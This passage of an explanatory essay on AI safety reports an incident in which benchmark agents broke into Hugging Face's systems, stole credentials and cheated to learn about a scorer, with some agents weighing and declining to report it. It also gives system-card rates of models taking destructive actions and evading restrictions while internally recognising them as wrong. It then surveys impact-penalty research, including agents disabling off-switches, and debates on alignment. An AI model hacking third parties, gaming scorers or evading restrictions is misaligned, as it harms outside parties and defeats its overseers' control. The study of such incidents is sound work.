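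The agents had already worked out what the flags were. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked, and hoped Hugging Face held private data that would help. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each.

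| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In about 60 of the 100 cases, the main motive was to get information about the scorer, and in about 30 it was to get solutions or earlier records. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

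The third row is an example of instrumental goals, which Omohundro predicted in 2008. Two-thirds of these agents sought infrastructure or credentials. Many of those METR studied had no clear plan for how the attack would help with their task and were looking for something that might be useful.

OpenAI's version of the test did not have the kind of scorer the agents imagined. According to METR, they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The incident is hard to classify because ignorance was only one cause of the harm. With perfect knowledge, the agents would still have cheated, but they would have had little reason to break into Hugging Face's computers. The other cause was that they gave the company's interests too little weight. Correcting either fault might have prevented the break-in, but only better motives would have made the agents safe in a later case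 where a break-in really would help.

Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results might help other agents, and one of them called this altruistic. The wrong objective was therefore not simply a desire for high marks.

The agents could tell that the break-in was wrong, and many wrote that it was. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The break-in therefore counts as misalignment rather than a mistake in Google DeepMind's terms.

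A few agents showed some restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

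No one seems to have weighed these risks and accepted them on other people's behalf. The agents could weigh risks carefully when their own scores were at stake. One planned to tamper with the scoring of its own work, but gave up the plan after estimating that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might spoil its task in more than 20%. METR quotes no similar estimate of the harm to Hugging Face.

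Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired outside specialists and told the police. When it published this account on 16 July, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data, and it didn't know whose AI was responsible.

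OpenAI had a warning on 4 July, when earlier agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. This was also a side effect, since the agents were using the service for other purposes. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages agents had left there. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and new agents were exchanging messages again by the next day.

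### How far to trust the investigation

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read only a fraction of more than a thousand very long records. It relied on AI for most of the analysis, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running on ExploitGym. The team had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

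The agreed scope also excluded three of the most important questions: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised these limits, and one argued that the report should not be called independent. Another noted that the AI doing the analysis tended to describe the agents too kindly.

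These are good reasons to doubt the exact counts in the table. The main finding about motive is better supported, because the agents wrote about the scorer constantly, both to each other and in their private reasoning. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

### Mistakes about laboratory safety

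Ignorance contributed to some of these incidents, but it is easier to isolate in a study of laboratory safety. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 AI models on the hazards of scientific work. News reports in January 2026 said all 19 had made potentially deadly mistakes. The models were only answering test questions, and nobody acted on their answers.

The test has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with pictures, and 404 realistic laboratory situations. For each situation, a model has to list the hazards or predict the result of a particular action.

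| Part of the test | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Multiple choice, with pictures | GPT-4o | 84.96% |
| Predicting consequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| Listing hazards | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

Even the best model got more than one in eight of the text questions wrong. In one example, GPT-4o had to pick the pair of chemicals that is more poisonous together than the sum of their separate effects. It chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both damage the liver, but their effects only add up. The right answer was alcohol with chlorinated solvents.

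The models did worst at listing hazards. They averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on the dangers of using equipment or materials improperly. GPT-4o-mini ranked first partly because it wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to name the right hazard. When every model had to give the same number of answers, the larger GPT-4o beat it.

Zhou and colleagues call the most common kind of error "misaligned safety priorities", meaning that a model focused on one hazard and neglected others that mattered more. These errors usually reflect ignorance rather than misalignment in the narrow sense, because a model can have the goal of keeping a chemist safe and still be wrong about what is most likely to hurt them.

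As with the robot's dirty camera, better alignment would help only if the model suspected that it had missed something and asked a safety officer to check its list. Users may not check the list themselves. More than 30% of graduate researchers surveyed at the University of Notre Dame expressed moderate or high trust in language models' suggestions.

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes how such gaps could cause accidents once agents run experiments themselves. It distinguishes malicious requests from harmless ones that involve a dangerous step. For example, an agent asked to make a useful compound might fail to check whether the compound is toxic or unstable.

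The models in the study are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better on the multiple-choice questions. Later studies have mostly used harder tasks. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) tested whether seven models could identify hazards in images of laboratories. Physics was among the hardest subjects, although it had been one of the easier ones in Zhou and colleagues' written scenarios. A model may correctly answer a question about laser or high-voltage safety and still fail to identify a violation in an image. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test for AI that controls robots, describes a related problem with transparent glassware, which is easy to overlook in an image.

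### How often agents take destructive actions

System cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of new models, provide better evidence of how common such behaviour is than individual incidents do. The table gives rates from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A completion is a single response from the model. The last row also covers earlier versions.

| Behaviour | Where Anthropic looked | Rate |
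|---|---|---|
| Taking a destructive action | Simulated tasks designed to tempt it | 0.3% of tests |
| Gaining extra access after a block | Training | 0.2% of episodes |
| Trying to get round limits on internet access | Training | 0.05% of episodes |
| Trying to get round restrictions | Use by Anthropic's staff | Under 0.01% of completions |

In the simulated tasks, the model took over a half-finished job that was hard to complete without side effects. It was short of time and couldn't reach a human. In another 0.5% of tests, the model gave up too easily, which also counted as a failure. Anthropic found that the model did significantly better on both measures than all of the company's earlier models.

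A second test used real work sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic rewound each session to just before that step and had the models continue from there. Mythos Preview took a destructive action less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

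At a rate of 0.3%, an agent that faced 1,000 situations as tempting as the simulated ones would have a 95% chance of doing something destructive at least once, if the outcomes were independent. Most work is less tempting, but companies run agents on an enormous scale. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 attempts to get round restrictions in every million completions.

Mythos Preview took reckless actions less often in tests than earlier models did, but Anthropic saw more incidents with it. The company attributes the increase mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to worse behaviour in early versions. It warns that the model's rare failures tend to have more dramatic consequences because the model is more capable. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic judged the overall risk from the model "very low, but higher than for previous models".

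The model often took actions that it represented internally as wrong. When researchers examined its internal activity during unwanted actions, they regularly found patterns associated with breaking rules or hiding things, even where its written reasoning contained no clear sign of this. That points to a fault in the model's objective, at least in the cases they analysed.

Alignment has not improved steadily with newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic (2026) rated their alignment as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, about equal to Claude Opus 4.8's, and better than that of all its other earlier models. The new models still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, with internal signs that they knew the actions were wrong.

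Tests may also make the models look safer than they are. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the sessions in Anthropic's main set, and it might behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic also tested the model for 24 hours before letting it work as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were monitoring the model's everyday work.

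### From these incidents to a catastrophe

Most of the damage was reversible. Replit restored Lemkin's database, and Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, although it could not undo the exposure of private data. Harm from a laboratory accident, such as an explosion, is harder to reverse. Zhou and colleagues cite official figures showing that accidental chemical releases in the United States killed 57 people between April 2020 and July 2024.

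The agents also had little power compared with a superintelligence. People could interrupt them, and Hugging Face shut them out two days after the main attack began. Their behaviour shows that an AI will sometimes do harm in pursuit of a trivial goal while knowing that nobody would approve. It gives no direct evidence about whether an AI could take over a planet, or whether the few agents that showed restraint would still do so if the stakes were higher.

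People hear about dramatic failures, but not about the millions of ordinary tasks that agents carry out. But some failures go unnoticed or are known only inside the companies. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically.

The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 700 joined, which is at most a few per cent. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Those 533 were not typical, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for a way to cheat and find the board. Still, most of the other agents may have stayed out of the attack only because they never heard of it.

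## Penalising an AI for changing the world

Someone asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, and it ended all the jobs. An impact penalty would give an AI a reason not to change far more than its task requires, without the designers having to list everything it should leave alone. If two plans achieve the goal about equally well, the AI would choose the less disruptive one.

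Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's total score as

U = u − μR,

where u is its score for the task, R is its impact on the world and μ sets how much the impact counts. They want an upper limit on u, so that no success can pay for unlimited damage.

Defining R is hard because every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for a different candidate, which changes who wins. They would not call this a high impact, because many small things could change the result of an election that close. They suggest choosing billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. R is then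 the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world could hardly avoid affecting some of them.

### What to compare the world with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into a baseline, which is the state of the world that designers use for comparison, and a measure of how far the actual world has moved from it. They tested different combinations of the two in gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares on a grid.

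The obvious baseline for measuring change is the world as the agent found it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to cross the room, but once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With two of the three measures of change they tried, this baseline led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. A powerful AI with the same penalty would have a reason to stop people from eating, building or doing anything else they can't undo.

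The designers could instead use an inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for leaving it alone. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase is destroyed. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back, because the vase would have broken without them and the penalty therefore treated an intact vase as a change. A medical AI built this way could cure a patient and then have a reason to let the patient die.

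Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli avoid this in *Conservative Agency* (2019) by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed harm, such as the harm from placing a vase on a moving belt, the agent simulates what would happen later with and without the action.

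This baseline also removes the incentive for some useful tidying up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door, so the penalty gives it no reason to do so.

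Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an AI driving along a winding road did nothing, it would soon crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an AI penalised for its effects compared with doing nothing would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A safer baseline would be to keep following the road, but somebody would have to define the safe default for each task.

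### A crate in a corner

The choice of measure matters too. In the room below, A is a robot, C is a crate, E is the exit and # is a wall. The robot can push the crate but can't pull it.

```
.  A  #  #
.  C  .  .
#  .  .  .
#  #  .  E
```

The robot earns 50 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 for each move, as in a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues. The fastest route takes 5 moves and scores 45, but it pushes the crate down into a corner, where it stays for good. The robot can instead walk round and push the crate to the right, which takes 7 moves and scores 43.

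A simple measure checks whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state. It can't after either route. Even if it pushes the crate to the right and later pushes it back, the robot ends up on the wrong side of the crate. Both routes carry the maximum penalty, so the robot takes the faster one. Krakovna and colleagues' agents failed in this way with every baseline.

Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

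d(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(*s′*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. R(*s*; *x*) measures how well the agent can reach state *x* from *s*. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can certainly reach *x* and 0 otherwise.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example counts only the position of the crate. At the start, the robot could leave the crate where it is or get it to any of five other squares: the one above, the one below, the one to the left and the two to the right. If it pushes the crate down, only one of the six positions remains possible, so the penalty is 5/6. If it pushes the crate to the right, it can no longer get the crate to the corner but can still reach the other five positions, so the penalty is 1/6.

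With a weight of λ on the penalty, the fast route scores 45 − 5λ/6 and the careful route scores 43 − λ/6. The robot takes the careful route once λ is above 3, but above 258 even that route scores less than zero, so the robot does better by standing still. The designers can therefore choose any weight between 3 and 258.

Real designers may have far less room in setting the penalty's weight. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps, then skip safe behaviour and become dangerous. In some cases there may be no safe setting, because people would notice and discuss anything the AI did, and a sufficiently clever AI would foresee the effects of that on politics and the economy. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem grows with ability, because an AI that predicts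 more consequences of each action is penalised for more of them.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary goals that it never actually pursues, and charges it for any change in how well it could pursue them. In state *s*, action *a* earns

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅).

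R(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then did its best at that goal. Dividing by the bottom sum adjusts for the scale of the auxiliary scores. In the crate room, suppose each of six auxiliary goals gives 1 point for getting the crate to a different one of the six squares. The top sum is 5 for the fast route and 1 for the careful one, and the bottom sum is 6, so the penalties are the same as before.

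Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together. Breaking a machine makes every goal that needs it harder to achieve, including goals the designers forgot to mention. In the crate test, five random goals were enough to protect the crate.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. In their test, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the agent penalised for all changes did not.

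The full method gave the best result in all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, compared with three for relative reachability. They attributed the difference mainly to the baseline and to counting gains, and expected relative reachability to do as well with the same choices. The successful agent had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned by trial and error without one disabled the switch.

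### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, intended as a "yardstick" for progress on side effects. It has billions of states, compared with dozens in earlier gridworlds. The test is based on the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives, dies or comes to life depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can develop in complicated ways. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disturb a pattern just by coming near it.

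*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for building grey patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green cells did not affect its score, but the researchers measured how far their final arrangement differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

Each agent trained for about five million steps. The AUP agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. Raising that number became the agent's only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and the rest learning the task while the penalty's weight gradually rose. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning method but had no penalty.

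| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Another agent had a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It did less damage than the AUP agent on two tasks, but earned less reward. Most of these worlds stayed still if left alone, so the agent caused most of the changes. Where new cells appeared at random, the naive agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

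These were good results for 2020, since the agent had no information about which cells mattered. But they were uneven, and the researchers could not fully explain them. For example, one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, although more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. When the researchers raised the final weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, they tested each agent on the worlds it had trained in, and side effects tended to increase when they used more worlds.

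### Language-model agents

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research raised a broader objection in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). Osogami argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. An AI agent working on the internet sees only a tiny part of the world it affects. This is a fair criticism of the original methods, because nobody can list the states of the internet or calculate how well an agent could achieve a random goal from each one.

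*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts these methods for agents that can't see everything, by calculating the penalty from the agent's beliefs about the world. The penalty is the average change in what the agent expects each auxiliary goal to be worth. Nayebi ranks low impact above the task but below obeying people, preserving their access to the off-switch and telling the truth.

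Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals with other AI models. Several smaller models score each action that the main agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious default. The weight of the penalty adjusts itself after each step:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

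where α is the rate of violations that people will accept and η sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate near 1 in 20.

This approach was tested on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its options. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

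| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target nearly halved the violations without reducing reward. The penalty did reduce performance in a programming test, where Overman and Bayati secretly told the main agent to plant security holes in about half the tasks. A 5% target held the rate of planted holes to 5%, but the agent solved only 14% of the problems, compared with 29% without the penalty.

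Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method does not suit very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, so the method would learn nothing from an accident that killed everyone.

Other work on language-model agents focuses on whether people can undo an action. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's possible commands from 0 to 1. A command scores high if another command exactly reverses it, lower if people can only partly make up for its effects, and 0 if it permanently uses something up. A booking with a 30% cancellation fee might score 0.7. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only better tools, not a better model or prompt, can make an action easier to reverse. Lemkin's data, for example, survived because Replit had built a way to roll back changes.

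### The theorem prover and the oceans

An impact penalty would probably restrain Minsky's theorem prover, because the machine can predict how much more it could achieve with each doubling of its computers, and AUP counts that gain as a change. Suppose that each doubling changes its auxiliary scores by 10% and that λ is 0.1, so the penalty for each doubling is 0.01 points. In the earlier example, the fourth doubling raised the machine's chance of a proof by only 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the penalty, so the machine would stop after the third, at 8 gigawatts instead of millions.

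The machine might still find a way round the penalty. AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so the machine could build a second machine that gathers computers for the proof and refuses to help with anything else. The first machine's abilities would then hardly grow, and its penalty might stay small.

The ocean AI is a harder case because restoring the oceans is itself a huge change. A penalty strong enough to prevent the loss of oxygen might also prevent the repair. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar difficulty, in which a low-impact AI would refuse to aim a laser that could deflect an asteroid about to hit the Earth. They propose using two AIs, each of which gives one of the two coordinates needed to aim the laser, on the assumption that the other AI is switched off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each AI's answer counts as low impact. This works only while neither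 AI finds out that the other is running.

Designers could instead exempt the intended change from the penalty, but the AI would still need to know which other changes matter. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen, and making the penalty larger or smaller would not correct this.

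AUP could similarly fail to protect the oxygen in the air. A machine doesn't need oxygen for most goals, so losing it might hardly change the auxiliary scores. The loss would count if some of the auxiliary goals depended on living people, but then the designers would have to choose those goals with people in mind, which would bring back some of the work the penalty was supposed to save.

### Effects the AI does not foresee

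A penalty can only include changes that the AI predicts. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI calculates its impact from its own probability estimates, and Nayebi's version uses the agent's beliefs throughout. If an AI exploring new physics has a theory that implies an experiment is harmless, it will calculate a penalty close to zero, even if the experiment would destroy the Earth.

A little doubt about the experiment's safety doesn't help much. Suppose the AI gives a one-in-a-million chance to a theory in which the experiment ends the world. Each auxiliary goal is worth 1 point now and nothing if the world ends, so its expected value falls by a millionth of a point, and the penalty is λ divided by a million. If the experiment is worth 1 point, λ has to be above a million to stop it. But the formula gives the same penalty to a change of a millionth of a point that is certain to happen. With that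 weight, the AI would also refuse any one-point task that was certain to change its other abilities by more than that, which probably means nearly every task.

### Avoiding new conditions

An AI could instead avoid whatever has never happened before, without having to predict the harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does roughly this. It keeps its most probable theories of the world, enough to make up, say, 95% of its belief. It then picks the plan whose worst result under any of those theories is best. When a human mentor seems likely to do better, it lets the mentor choose.

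Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designers want, never be the first to cause a given event. The designers don't need to have thought of the event. Over time the agent also performs at least about as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. The 95% set would exclude a theory with a one-in-a-million probability, and the agent would be sure to consider that theory only if the set covered at least 99.9999% of its belief. The set would then include many other improbable theories, perhaps some in which ordinary actions are fatal. The proof also assumes that the agent's initial theories include the true one, and nobody could carry out the full calculation in practice.

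The guarantee applies to welcome events as well as disasters. An agent that never does anything for the first time won't make a new material or find a new source of energy unless its mentor takes the decisive step. Extensive exploration is dangerous, though. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent which explores enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally in any environment must make every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible.

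A middle course needs a way to judge how new an experiment is. Every experiment is new in some respect, and which differences matter depends on the laws of physics the AI is trying to discover. Osogami suggests limiting how many steps an agent takes without human involvement, and raising the limit by one step when sequences of the current length have proved very safe. This assumes that people can recognise and exclude any single harmful action. That is reasonable for office work, but in a laboratory, switching on a machine might be fatal even if nobody had reason to think it dangerous.

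### Asking for approval

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a large penalty could prompt the AI to ask its designers about a plan instead of abandoning it. People could then approve the repair of the oceans and reject the catalyst. For effects that the AI can't predict, it would have to ask whenever a situation was unfamiliar.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how often an agent would need to ask a mentor for help. In their model, each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. They proved that, in general, an agent that ever stops asking is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

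If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, the agent can gradually stop asking for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. Both conditions seem realistic for a medical AI that sees many similar patients. They are much less realistic for unknown physics, where a small change can greatly alter the outcome, as it did in Strumia's simulation of electron beams.

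The agent is also guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor. A doctor usually knows what to do when a medical AI asks for help, but no physicist knows whether a truly new experiment is safe.

Current agents may not reliably ask for clarification, even when a person could easily provide it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports an experiment in which small language models were trained on examples of what not to do. When new tasks left it unclear which contact the user meant, none of the models had learned to ask.

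Requiring approval for each experiment would greatly slow research. If a panel needed a week to review each one, 100,000 experiments would take about 1,900 years. People could save time by approving whole classes of experiment at once, starting with those that nature has already carried out many times. An AI could still learn a lot under that rule, because physicists have explored only a small part of what cosmic rays and stars do. But it would need special permission to create conditions that have never existed, and the panel would have to weigh an unknown danger against a discovery of unknown value.

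## Whether alignment is the main safeguard

Nielsen, a former quantum computing researcher, argues that most of the danger would remain even if developers solved alignment and every AI they built tried to do what its operators wanted. He calls alignment a subsidiary goal, which helps make superintelligence safe but which people easily mistake for safety itself. He compares people who make this mistake to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics and trains only their arms. Stronger arms help at first, but they aren't enough to make an Olympic swimmer.

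### Nielsen's argument

The argument starts with a general point about science, that people who understand something deeply enough to improve it can usually make it worse too. Quantum mechanics gave people semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also led to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the danger.

A superintelligence would speed up discovery. It might quickly find a danger that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. Nielsen thinks the risk then depends on how much destructive power exists, regardless of whether a person or a machine holds it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he points out that a completely obedient AI could do enormous damage if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult.

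Developers can train an AI to refuse such orders, but Nielsen expects other people to undo the training. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that a freely available model could be retrained for a few hundred dollars to give far more help with dangerous pathogens. Armies and intelligence agencies would also want versions with fewer limits. People disagree about what an AI should refuse to do, whereas nature is the same for everyone who studies it. He concludes that an unrestricted AI will always be easier to build than an aligned one.

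The most controversial step is the claim that alignment research makes matters worse. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This made ChatGPT polite enough to sell, and its success set off a race to build more powerful systems. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he writes that AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that people could easily provoke into saying terrible things.

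In 2023 Nielsen was "genuinely torn" about whether safety researchers should do such work, because it might be the only way to learn how to build safe systems. By 2025 he had decided that one more person working on it would almost never help. He wrote that many of the people doing alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and that he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

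Whether Nielsen is wrong depends partly on how much sooner alignment research makes superintelligence arrive. Suppose that a superintelligence has a 20% chance of destroying the world because it is misaligned, and that alignment research would halve this. Suppose also that there is a separate 30% chance that it uncovers something the world can't cope with, and that each lost year of preparation adds 2 percentage points to this second risk. Without the research, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If the research brings superintelligence forward by two years, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.66, or 59%. If it brings it forward by five years, the chance falls to 54%. The research lowers the chance of survival if it brings superintelligence forward by about four years or more. These numbers are invented, and Nielsen doesn't estimate how many years of preparation have been lost to alignment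 research or how much a year of preparation would reduce the risk.

### The urn of inventions

Nielsen's argument relies on an idea from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball by luck rather than care.

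The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make governments cooperate. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

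Bostrom describes four ways this could happen. The last column of the table covers an AI aligned only with whoever is using it.

| Bostrom's example | Cause of the disaster | What the AI would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want mass destruction | Help them, unless its developers have trained it to refuse |
| A country that launches its nuclear weapons first can escape retaliation | Each government fears that the other will attack | Advise its own side, perhaps to attack |
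| Greenhouse gases warm the planet several times as much as they really do | Many people each gain from doing slight harm | Help each user to gain |
| A physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter | Nobody knows about the danger | Look for the danger, and perhaps miss it |

Only the physics experiment is an accident from pure ignorance. Under Bostrom's strict definition, the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all cooperated perfectly, because they misjudged the costs and thought the benefits outweighed them. In the skiing argument, by contrast, the AI knows the odds and accepts them.

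He also shows how easily ignorance and rivalry can combine. Suppose the Manhattan Project's physicists had calculated a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would build one first. Nobody would have intended the disaster. Better knowledge of physics could have prevented it, but so could an agreement that both sides trusted, because it would have given the physicists the time they needed.

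Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has enough evidence to be confident it is false.

### Misuse and accident

Most of Nielsen's 2025 essay concerns deliberate harm. Its main example is a doomsday cult member who asks a superintelligence to design a deadly virus. The point about removing an AI's safeguards also concerns misuse, since someone has to want to remove them.

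Other examples in the essay involve no ill will. Scientists began work on parts of mirror life out of curiosity, and many publicly gave it up once they understood that mirror bacteria might spread unchecked. Researchers who modified the mousepox virus accidentally made it deadly to vaccinated mice.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives accidents more prominence and opens with Castle Bravo as an example of "dangerous capabilities, latent in nature". Like Bostrom, Nielsen repeats the doubtful explanation that lithium-7 made the bomb so powerful.

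Nielsen resists dividing misuse sharply from rogue AI because how people deal with one affects the other. But the difference between misuse and accident matters a good deal to the argument. Nature may contain dangers that a superintelligence would find sooner than people would, and these could lead to either misuse or accidents. The claim that alignment is unstable applies much less to accidents, because a laboratory that wants to survive has no reason to retrain its AI to ignore dangers, although it might do so carelessly or to save time.

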